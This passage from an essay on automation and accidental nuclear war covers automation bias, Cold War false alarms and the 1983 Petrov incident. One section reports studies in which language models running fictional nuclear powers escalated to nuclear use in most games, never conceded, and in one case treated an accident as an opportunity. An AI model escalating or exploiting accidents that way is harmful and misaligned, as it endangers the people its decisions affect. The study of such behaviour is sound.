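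The comparison with airliners is less persuasive. Airlines make millions of flights a year, and investigators study the crashes, so engineers learn which faults matter and correct them. Nuclear forces have no such supply of real cases. They can learn from false alarms, but few have been serious.

Better data processing could reduce false alarms and missed attacks at the same time, which moving a threshold cannot do. In the hypothetical detector described earlier, harmless flashes scored 0 on average and real launches scored 3. Suppose better software raises the average score of real launches to 4 and changes nothing else.

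| Detector | Threshold | False alarm, per harmless flash | Missed attack, per real launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| Improved, used to cut both errors | 2 | 2% | 2% |
| Improved, used only to cut false alarms | 2.5 | 0.6% | 7% |
| Improved, used by a state that mainly fears missing an attack | 1 | 16% | 0.1% |

The improved detector is better in every row, but in the last row it produces more than twice as many false alarms as the original. A government that worries most about missing an attack could use the new accuracy to make its system more sensitive.

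According to research by Lora Saalman, Chinese officials fear a missed attack more than a false alarm, while American officials are more concerned about false alarms. Horowitz and colleagues, who cite this research, expect a country that is confident its forces would survive a first strike to be more cautious with automation, because a missed attack would harm it less. The countries most interested in automation may therefore be those least inclined to use it to reduce false alarms.

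### When people defer to the machine

Automation can raise the risk of an accident even if the president still decides whether to launch, because it may make people more likely to believe an alarm. If better software removed 90% of false alarms, but the chance that the president believed any given false alarm rose from 1% to 10%, the number of mistaken launches would stay the same.

Research on automation bias gives some reason to expect a change in that direction. The bias takes two forms. In errors of commission, people act on a machine's wrong advice, as when a president believes a false alarm. In errors of omission, they fail to act because the machine gave no alert, as when warning officers overlook an attack that the sensors missed. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was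 consistently highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Officers who work with a reliable warning system likewise get little practice in questioning its reports.

This happened at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Both times, operators had the final say on whether to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. Army investigators found that Patriot crews had a culture of "trusting the system without question".

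In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; final version 2024) tested who is most prone to automation bias. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented only adults in cities. Respondents identified an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The difference between the two answers shows how much the advice influenced them.

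People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to show algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this pattern and attribute it to overconfidence, since people with a little knowledge think they understand the technology but cannot yet recognise its limits. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also made a difference.

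The last of these results matters for the argument about testing. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted that people would rely more on a human or machine adviser that they believed had more testing and training. If warning officers react this way, thorough testing would make false alarms rarer but also make officers less likely to question the ones that remain, which could offset part of the safety gain.

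Military training may reduce automation bias. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same experiment to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 236 of the 529 they invited completed it. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier public samples. But the public had taken part before July 2023, about two years before the cadets, and chatbots had become much more familiar in between. Those two years may explain part of the difference, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove training was the cause. Horowitz is an author of both experiments, so replication by other researchers would be useful.

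The results suggest that experience matters a great deal for anyone who must check a nuclear warning. Warning officers work with their system every day and can learn how it fails. A president sees it only in occasional exercises and real alarms, and may know just enough to be overconfident. If officers get better at questioning the system's warnings and presidents do not, it would be safer to catch a false alarm before it reaches the president.

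The experiments differ from missile warning in ways that could make automation bias stronger or weaker. Respondents made their own judgement before they received any advice, whereas a warning officer may have only the machine's output to look at, although a second sensor can partly substitute for an independent judgement. On the other hand, respondents had no special reason to find an enemy aircraft surprising, while an officer on a quiet day would find it hard to believe a report that nuclear war had begun. Horowitz and Kahn also cite earlier research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose. During a crisis the same report would seem more plausible, so the officer's disbelief would offer the least protection when it was most needed.

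The design of the display also matters. Horowitz and colleagues note that in the 1983 alarm the Soviet system displayed "launch" and "missile strike", although its sensors had measured only a flash. A screen that showed "flash" would have left the officer to decide what the flash meant. That takes longer, but it makes clear to the officer that the signal needs interpreting.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

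Recent studies have put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of fictional nuclear powers. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games among OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. Each game was between two fictional countries that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. There were seven scenarios, including a dispute over resources and a fear of being struck first.

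On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It chose without knowing its opponent's action for that turn. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on the battlefield, and in 76% at least one threatened a strategic nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

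GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A developer who had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it far more restrained than it was. This supports the pessimists' general point about unforeseen conditions, though GPT-5.2 is a different kind of system from a missile detector.

Payne also built accidents into the games. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that the simulation would replace it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident was told it was unintended. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and an accident raised it to all-out war. Some models also tried to exploit their accidents. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might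 now think it unpredictable, and treated this as an opportunity.

These results show how the models chose to act in a crisis that was real within the game. The models never had to decide whether a report of incoming missiles was true, and Payne set the accident rate himself, so the games cannot measure how often an automated system would launch by mistake. They suggest, however, that an accident is worse when a country has already escalated close to all-out war. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a set of tests for newer models, likewise concerns choices about escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control.

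The 21 games between fictional countries are a small sample even as evidence about choices, and Payne expected newer versions to replace the three models soon. He cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that did compare models with humans, and found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. A government that connected such a model to nuclear weapons would have to worry about deliberate launches as well as accidental ones. But Payne notes that nobody proposes doing so, and a simple launcher with fixed rules would not weigh options.

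### Where the two sides part

The case that automation does not make accidents more likely depends on future false alarms resembling past ones. If they do, engineers can record each alarm, test later systems against it and make mistakes steadily rarer. But if each serious alarm has a cause that nobody had considered, an automated system could pass every test based on earlier alarms and still launch in response to the next one.

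Pessimists also imagine an officer who notices that nothing else in the world suggests a war, while optimists imagine a tired or frightened officer who misreads a screen. Leaving other errors aside, if leaders would believe half of all serious false alarms, a machine that acted on half of them would be just as safe. If leaders would believe only one in a thousand, it is hard to see how any machine could do as well.

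Even if the two sides agreed about the technology and the people, they could disagree about governments. Greater accuracy lowers the risk only if a government uses some of it to reduce false alarms, and only if people keep checking a system that is nearly always right. A government could decide either matter differently in a crisis. The disagreements about technology and people are easier to examine, because the Cold War left records of what caused the false alarms and how people recognised them.

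## American false alarms from 1960 to 1980

Between 1960 and 1980 the moon, an overheated motor, test data and a computer chip each set off a false alarm in the American early-warning system. Historians have had to reconstruct the alarms of the early 1960s from scattered records. Many more records exist for those of 1979 and 1980, including a Senate report, government audits and memos that officials wrote to President Jimmy Carter within days of the alarms.

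### The moon, a dead line and a test tape

On 5 October 1960 a new radar at Thule, in Greenland, indicated that dozens of missiles were flying towards North America. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, NORAD went to its highest level of alert before officials worked out that the radar had detected the moon rising over Norway.

A radar measures distance by timing an echo. The moon's echo takes about 2.6 seconds to return, and a missile radar sends out many pulses in that time. If its computer matches every echo to the latest pulse, it will underestimate the distance to anything whose echo returns after the next pulse has gone out. For example, if a radar sends 30 pulses a second, radio waves travel 10,000 km between pulses. Because they must go out and back, the greatest distance the radar can measure is 5,000 km. The moon is about 384,000 km away, which is 76 ×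 5,000 km plus 4,000 km. The computer would therefore report an object 4,000 km away, where a missile might well be.

Officers soon recognised the Thule alarm as false, as the National Security Archive reports in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers on false alarms. They had good reason to doubt it because Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York for a United Nations meeting. Engineers later adjusted the system to reject the moon's echoes.

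On 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, lost its lines to NORAD and to Thule at the same moment. An attack on both places would have had the same effect, and a coincidence seemed unlikely because the lines were supposed to follow separate routes. SAC ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The crew of a B-52 bomber that SAC had in the air near Thule reached the base by radio and confirmed that nothing had happened to it. In the usual account, all the lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The obvious repair was to put the lines on separate routes.

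The third alarm came during the Cuban missile crisis and remained almost unknown until the political scientist Scott Sagan described it in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his history of accidents in the American nuclear forces. Shortly before 9 a.m. on 28 October 1962, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit the area around Tampa, Florida. The predicted time of impact was only minutes away and passed before anyone had responded. Detectors registered no nuclear explosion. Someone at the radar had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba just as a satellite came over the horizon, so a real object seemed to confirm the simulated one. The military had hurriedly turned the radar towards Cuba because of the crisis, and the operators had not received the usual notice that a satellite was due.

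### NORAD's network in 1979

By 1979 infrared satellites supplemented the radars, and a computer system called 427M, under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, combined the reports from both. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which examines government programmes for Congress, reviewed the system in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Air Force had made NORAD use the armed forces' standard computers, which were not designed to process data as it arrived, so programmers had to write more complicated software. The system grew to 84 computers and more than 10 million instructions, and by 1981 it was five years behind schedule.

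Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the warning system for the Senate Armed Services Committee after the alarms of June 1980. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980), lists four command posts that received warnings: NORAD, SAC's headquarters in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and the newest coastal radars sent their data directly to all four. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on the results. An officer at the Pentagon could therefore compare data on a submarine attack received directly from the sensors with the results from NORAD's computers.

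When the data looked suspicious, the command posts held a telephone conference. A missile display conference brought in only the duty officers and happened routinely, more than 1,500 times in 1979. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and some forces took steps to survive an attack. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

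A computer error had already caused a threat assessment conference in June 1978. According to a *Daily Report Item* (1978) by William Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the conference lasted seven minutes, until NORAD found the error in the computer of a radar that would have been among the last to detect a real attack. Hart and Goldwater count four more such conferences from January 1979 to June 1980. Two of them began with real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the west coast mistook part of an old rocket, about to fall out of orbit, for a submarine-launched missile. In March 1980, Soviet submarines launched missiles in a training exercise, and one missile's possible landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom wrote in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that this conference ended after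 five minutes, when it became clear that the missiles would come down in Kamchatka.

The other two conferences were about attacks that existed only in the computers.

### Test data on live screens, 9 November 1979

At about 10:50 a.m. Washington time on 9 November 1979, screens at the command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400. NORAD had been testing new software with a simulated attack, and the simulated data had somehow reached the live warning display. The system then automatically passed the warning to other command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

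The simulation was meant to look like a nuclear war, so NORAD's staff could not dismiss it at a glance. In a report to Carter that Odom forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained how officers had recognised it. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed things that would not happen in a real attack. The warning satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them had detected none. The Pentagon had called a threat assessment conference, and according to Brown its participants rejected the warning less than six minutes after it appeared.

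Other accounts give different times. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that test data reached the live system for three minutes, and that NORAD took eight minutes to declare that it was confident no attack was under way. Brown's time may be for the conference's judgement, and NORAD may have made its formal statement a little later.

Accounts differ on how far the alert spread. Ten fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, also took off, without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, but Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert of any nuclear forces. The *New York Times* reported a "low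 level alert" at missile bases.

Brown's account deserves the most weight on this point because he had the military's records and was writing in secret to a president who could question him about them. He did have reasons to make the alert look small, and missile crews might have received a preliminary warning that he did not count as a change of alert. But he is unlikely to have accidentally left out crews boarding the bombers, especially since he reported that the fighters and the command post took off.

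The most familiar explanation of the alarm, that a technician put a training tape into the wrong computer, is also doubtful. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives this explanation in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, and Pentagon officials told reporters much the same in 1979. The National Security Archive considers it a distortion, because the data came from a planned software test and reached the warning display in a way nobody could explain. The U.S. Space Force also describes a scheduled test, which was supposed to use an offline backup system.

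Brown assured Carter that the same thing could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. He could not really have known this, since the rule would prevent a recurrence only if someone had caused the alarm by deciding to connect the computers. Four months later NORAD's commander, James Hartinger, was still unsure whether a person, the computer or both had caused the alarm, and NORAD never reproduced the failure.

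Moving the tests out of the mountain was a better fix. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm, but the request had failed for lack of money. Afterwards the government built a $16 million test centre in Colorado Springs, with no electrical or physical connection to the live system. Hart and Goldwater note that it was approved in less than two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18. It began operating on 29 September 1980.

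### The false attacks of May and June 1980

On 28 May 1980, SAC's screen showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. NORAD began to look for a technical fault. The fault returned on 3 June and lasted much longer. The sequence below starts at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time that day and combines Hart and Goldwater's account with the timings that Brown gave Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

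| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, and seconds later 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2–6 | SAC's screen clears, and the crews shut down their engines but stay on board |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles, apparently reported by the northern radars |
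| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| Shortly after 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 land-based missiles that have already landed, and the duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| Before 32 | NORAD declares that there is no attack |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC had telephoned NORAD as soon as the missiles appeared, and NORAD's officers replied that they could see none. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers jumped about randomly instead of growing as they would in a real attack, and screens at different command posts showed different attacks. By the time the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles as having landed, the fact that the officers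 reading it were still alive was further evidence of the error.

The alert still lasted half an hour, mostly because the military decides whether to protect its aircraft separately from whether to retaliate. Bombers on the ground are easy targets, so SAC started their engines on any sign of an attack, even a doubtful one. The national airborne command post also taxied out, according to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown. By the time it was in position for take-off, the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screen, and an officer there told the crew to wait.

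The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed in the air for several hours. The Pentagon's duty officer had called the threat assessment conference to make sure everybody knew the alarm was false, but under the standing procedures such a conference was itself a signal to prepare the aircraft for launch. No fighters took off this time, which suggests that NORAD had learned something from the November false alarm.

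The error recurred at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and its crews again ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Two minutes later, the duty officers held a missile display conference. NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the warning, and SAC's alert ended after 17 minutes. GAO lists this among the threat assessment conferences, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House note to Brzezinski, reports that it stayed below that level. The note is better evidence because it was written that day.

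The sources also differ on whether NORAD caused the second alarm deliberately. Hart and Goldwater write that NORAD had set up its computers as they had been on 3 June, hoping to repeat the error so that engineers could locate it. Brown did not mention such an experiment in his 7 June memo to Carter. He wrote that technicians had installed a program to catch the error if it recurred, but that the program had failed to do so. The accounts could both be true, in which case NORAD was trying to produce false warnings on a line where SAC still had to treat warnings as real.

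### The chip and the message

The computers that analysed the sensor data worked properly throughout. The false numbers came from a minicomputer that turned their results into messages for the other command posts. It sent messages constantly, even when there was nothing to report, to confirm that the lines were working. These idle messages had the same format as a warning of a real attack, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. When a chip in the minicomputer failed, some of the zeros turned into 2s. The 2s appeared at random command posts and in random parts of the message.

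Hart and Goldwater identify the chip as a 74175, a common 46-cent part that stores four binary digits. In binary, zero is 0000 and two is 0010, so one wrong digit is enough to turn an idle message into a report of missiles.

NORAD's own screens received their information by another route, and it had no display of the messages it was sending out. Its officers therefore told SAC, correctly, that they saw no missiles, while their equipment was reporting 200 to SAC.

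GAO placed much of the blame on the missing checks. A simple way to check a message is to send the sum of its digits along with it. An idle message of 000 would carry the sum 0. If a fault changed the message to 200, its digits would add up to 2 instead of 0, and the receiving computer would detect the error. NORAD added a stronger check of this kind, called a cyclic redundancy check, only after the June alarms.

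The evidence that the chip was at fault is good but incomplete. The contractor Ford Aerospace concluded that the chip was the cause, and laboratories that examined the tarnish on its pins found that the tarnish had not made it fail. But in mid-June the Pentagon official in charge of the investigation was not yet certain. In July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Whatever the fault was, it could look like an attack because of the message format and the lack of checks.

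NORAD switched to a backup computer after the 6 June alarm, and the command posts kept a voice line permanently open so that an officer could contradict a false display at once. More lasting changes followed:

- NORAD's idle messages became ordinary communications tests, with no place for a number of missiles.
- New software compared each outgoing message with the information that had gone into it.
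- NORAD's command post got a display of everything it was sending, and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning went out.
- SAC's duty officer, who had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first, under most conditions.

The change to SAC's orders protects against more kinds of fault than the other changes. The technical repairs would stop a faulty chip from adding nonexistent missiles to an outgoing message, but an officer who compares two sources can catch errors from any part of NORAD's computers, including errors like the one in November 1979.

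Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been at all close to nuclear war in June 1980, since people had to approve every step and had judged the data correctly. They were less sure that the same people could have managed a real attack if stray data had come just before it. An "air of confusion" had followed the discovery of the error, and the checklists did not cover such a case. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real warning.

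Sagan is less reassured by the good outcome. He points out that the officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if the two countries had been in a serious political crisis. A real test launch would have given the sensors something to detect, and a crisis would have made the warning easier to believe. As part of a wider argument about accidents in complex systems, he also objects that blaming a cheap chip or a careless technician draws attention away from the design of the system.

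### Which night did Odom wake Brzezinski?

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the 1996 memoirs of Robert Gates, who had worked on Carter's National Security Council staff and heard it from Brzezinski. Odom called Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski told him to confirm the launch, find out the targets, and check that SAC was launching its aircraft. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought that everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing.

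The National Security Archive (2012) and Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) date the calls to 9 November 1979. Kimball (2019), in *Arms Control Today*, tells the story in nearly the same words but dates it to 3 June 1980.

The time of day in the story fits the June alarm better than the November one. The November alarm came mid-morning, although UPI (2019) and others have moved it to 3 a.m., perhaps to fit the story. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and ended just before three. Odom was certainly awake for it, because he monitored the Pentagon's conference call and described it as "eerie".

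The rest of the evidence is less clear about which alarm Gates describes. He ends his account with someone putting exercise tapes into the computer, which happened in November. The 2,200 missiles resemble the false 2s of June, but the 250 could equally be the 200 or so submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's screen in November. Odom also had a night-time call about the falling rocket on 3 October 1979. He told Brzezinski afterwards that it had made him wonder how to spend the last four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). That alarm involved a single missile, and Odom's memo *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) suggests that Brzezinski was not on the call, because Odom wrote in it that the duty officer should technically have brought Brzezinski in.

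Odom's reported warning to Brzezinski most likely dates from June 1980, and the version in Gates's memoirs probably combines two alarms. The story may also overstate how close the danger came. On 3 June the Pentagon's screen showed no missiles until 12 minutes after the first display at SAC, and by then officers at the command posts already thought the data were false. If Odom did tell Brzezinski that 2,200 missiles were coming, he was passing on a number that the people responsible for it did not believe. That would be alarming for a different reason, because the president's adviser would have heard about the missiles before he heard about the doubts.

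### What the public heard

American newspapers reported the November alarm within two days. The *New York Times* printed the story of the wrong tape, along with its sources' assurance that the warning had not been urgent enough to notify top officials. The National Security Archive considers this assurance misleading because it dates the calls to Brzezinski to the day of the alarm. If the calls came in June instead, the assurance may have been correct. Hart visited NORAD the month after the alarm and asked why nobody had told the president or the defence secretary at the time.

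The assurance alarmed Soviet leaders. On 14 November Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote privately to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly disturbed that American leaders had apparently not known about it. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign and feared it would bring anti-nuclear protesters onto the streets. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the Soviet leaders had reason to worry. He wrote that false alerts were not rare and that he was disturbed by how complacently officials handled them. The American reply, delivered on 4 December, called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

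In June 1980 Brown wrote that he wanted the military to be "brutally honest internally" and to make its repairs "with a minimum of publicity", but the *Washington Post* had already reported the 3 June alarm the day before. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission at once, because critics would not accept an investigation run by Brown's department.

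On 7 June, Brown told Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". A week later, in *False Missile Alerts* (1980), he gave Carter points for answering the press, including that ambiguous computer data could never lead to an irreversible step and that officers had recognised the false alarms within two or three minutes. Brown did believe in the human safeguards, and had told Carter so in both memos, but the points for the press left out his doubts about the computers.

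Officials then briefed reporters on the faulty chip, and on 18 June the *New York Times* traced the alarms to a "46¢ item". Some journalists asked whether Soviet warning officers who saw American bombers preparing to take off might raise their own alert and set off a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official could only say that he hoped the Soviet system was as secure as the American one.

Most of the details soon became public. Hart and Goldwater published an unclassified version of their report in October 1980, and GAO's review followed in May 1981. By then the alarms had become part of the public debate about nuclear weapons. *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War*, a 1981 article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, used the senators' findings to argue that the danger was real, and singled out the Pacific command aircraft that had taken off after the all-clear. The six-second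 alarm of 28 May stayed secret until 2012, when the National Security Archive brought it to public notice from a memo so heavily censored that readers still could not tell what had happened.

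## The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at Serpukhov-15, a military base about 70 km southwest of Moscow, reported that the United States had launched one missile at the Soviet Union, and then four more. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. Newspapers and film-makers have since called him the man who saved the world. Historians know less about this alarm than about the American ones. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, found almost no documents on Soviet warning errors and relied mainly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. These sources explain the error fairly well but give much less support to the idea that Petrov prevented a war.

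### A tense autumn

On 1 September 1983, the Soviet Air Defence Forces shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The same service ran the early-warning satellites. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, about ten minutes' flight from the western Soviet Union.

Soviet leaders also received estimates of the danger of an American attack from VRYAN, the KGB computer program described earlier. Its data were selective and tended to confirm their fears. From 1981, KGB officers abroad watched the people who would have to carry out an American first strike. VRYAN did not detect missiles, and nothing suggests that Petrov knew its estimates, but a leader who trusted them would have found a satellite alarm easier to believe.

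In November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which commanders practised using tactical nuclear weapons in Europe. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, write that Soviet leaders worried it was a cover for a real invasion. How frightened they were is still disputed. Maloney (2016), who had access to records of the exercise in the early 1990s as the Canadian Army's NATO historian, sees no consensus even on what kind of situation 1983 was. Petrov's alarm came more than a month before the exercise, so Able Archer matters mostly for judging what the same alarm might have led to in November.

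### How the Oko satellites looked for missiles

The satellites belonged to a system called Oko, an old Russian word for "eye". Each carried a telescope with a mirror about 50 cm across and an infrared sensor. According to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), the sensor could detect a burning rocket motor against the blackness of space but not against the Earth's surface. The satellites therefore had to look at the American missile fields almost sideways, so that a rising missile would appear above the edge of the planet.

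This limits where the satellite can be. If it stands at an angle θ above the horizontal as seen from the missile, its line of sight continues beyond the missile at the same angle below the horizontal. The line misses the Earth only if θ is smaller than the limit given by

cos θ = *R* / (*R* + *h*),

where *R* is the Earth's radius (about 6,378 km) and *h* is the missile's height. For a motor that burns out 200 km up, the limit is about 14°. Podvig gives about 12°, which would leave some margin for the atmosphere.

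To get this view, the Soviet Union put the satellites into elongated Molniya orbits, which it already used for communications. The low point of the orbit is about 600 km above the southern hemisphere. The high point is about 39,700 km above the northern hemisphere, roughly a tenth of the distance to the moon according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. A satellite moves slowest at the high point, so it spends much of its time over northern Europe, with the American missile fields at the edge of its view. Each satellite could watch the fields for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four satellites.

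American warning satellites look down at the Earth from geostationary orbit, where they stay above the same point on the equator. Writers usually say the Soviet Union chose a different approach because it lacked sensors good enough to do this. Podvig accepts that reason and adds several others. The Soviet Union wanted to detect only land-based missiles launched from American territory, because it did not consider submarine missiles a serious threat to its own forces. A geostationary satellite looking straight down on the United States would have been out of sight of every ground station on Soviet soil. Launches to geostationary orbit also cost more, which made little sense for satellites that lasted less than two years on average.

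Oko was still unreliable in 1983. Of the first 13 satellites, only seven had worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 satellites destroyed themselves this way. The military had formally accepted the system for service in December 1982, although Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) says it was not fully ready. Podvig's list of launches shows only seven satellites working on the night of the alarm. Another had destroyed itself in August, and one launched in July had never reached its working orbit. Forden and colleagues write that nine were in orbit that night, but that was the planned number.

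### One launch, then four more

Petrov was a software engineer and deputy head of the department that handled Oko's "combat algorithms". He spent most of his time improving the software but regularly commanded the control room for 12-hour shifts. The Sun Journal describes a room the size of a gymnasium, with Petrov's post on a mezzanine above it. When the alarm sounded, 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked at him. He shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get on with their work.

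The computer had reported a single launch. Over the next few minutes it reported four more, and the warning changed from a launch to a "missile attack". The crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction. They could also look at the satellite pictures without relying on the computer's interpretation, and these did not confirm any launch. Petrov then told the command centre of the early-warning army, the next level up, that he judged the alarm to be false.

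According to Forden and colleagues, Soviet radars could give leaders at most 15 minutes' warning of an American missile's half-hour flight. The Soviet Union had added Oko to extend this to about 30 minutes, but only one kind of sensor provided evidence during the extra time. Leaders who wanted radar confirmation still had to wait until about halfway through the missile's flight.

This timing affects one of the reasons writers give for Petrov's decision. RFE/RL and Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* both mention that ground radars had detected nothing. If Petrov reported within a few minutes of the alarm, the radars could not yet have detected even a real attack, so the lack of a detection was not evidence of a false alarm. He told the South China Morning Post, in *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*, that he reported first and then had to wait to find out whether he was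 right. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, puts the wait at about 23 minutes. By then real missiles would have been about seven minutes from their targets, and the radars should have been tracking them for some time. The radars may have reassured Petrov later, but at the start his only other sensor evidence was the satellite pictures.

### Petrov's reasons for doubt

Petrov had learned to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, because a smaller one would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He could not see why anyone would start a nuclear war with five. He also thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense autumn, and he did not trust the new Oko system. False alarms had happened before, and as one of Oko's engineers he knew its faults better than most duty officers would have.

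Bayes' rule shows how much these doubts could matter. Under the rule, the odds of an attack after new evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the chance of seeing that evidence in an attack and divided by the chance of seeing it without one. As an invented example, suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night is 1 in 10,000, and the system raises a serious false alarm once in 100 nights. When an alarm sounds, the odds of an attack are 1 to 100. If one attack in 50 would begin with five missiles or fewer, while half of all false alarms would show so few, then seeing so few missiles lowers the odds by a factor of 25, to 1 to 2,500.

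If the system had raised a serious false alarm only once in 10,000 nights, the final odds would have been 1 to 25, or about a 4% chance that missiles were on the way. A crisis that made an attack 100 times more likely would have had the same effect. Petrov's experience with an unreliable system therefore helped him dismiss the report of five missiles, which might have been much harder to do during a war in Europe.

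Petrov sometimes said he had relied on intuition rather than calculation. He told the South China Morning Post that if he had used only his brain, he would have had to report a real strike. In a 2013 interview he said that he had never been sure the alarm was false. He also thought that his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have reported an attack if they had been on duty. That is only his opinion, but it suggests that another officer with the same screens might have decided differently.

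### Sunlight on high clouds

The military set up a commission of inquiry that reported to the defence minister. The commission reportedly found that Oko's software had misinterpreted the signal in difficult lighting conditions. Forden and colleagues later worked out how this could have happened.

In one reconstruction, the satellite on watch was Cosmos 1382, near the top of its orbit. Northern Europe below it was dark, but it was daytime in the United States. A line from the satellite to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, would have pointed at the sun just when the alarm sounded. Sunlight from beyond the missile field could therefore glance off high clouds towards the satellite.

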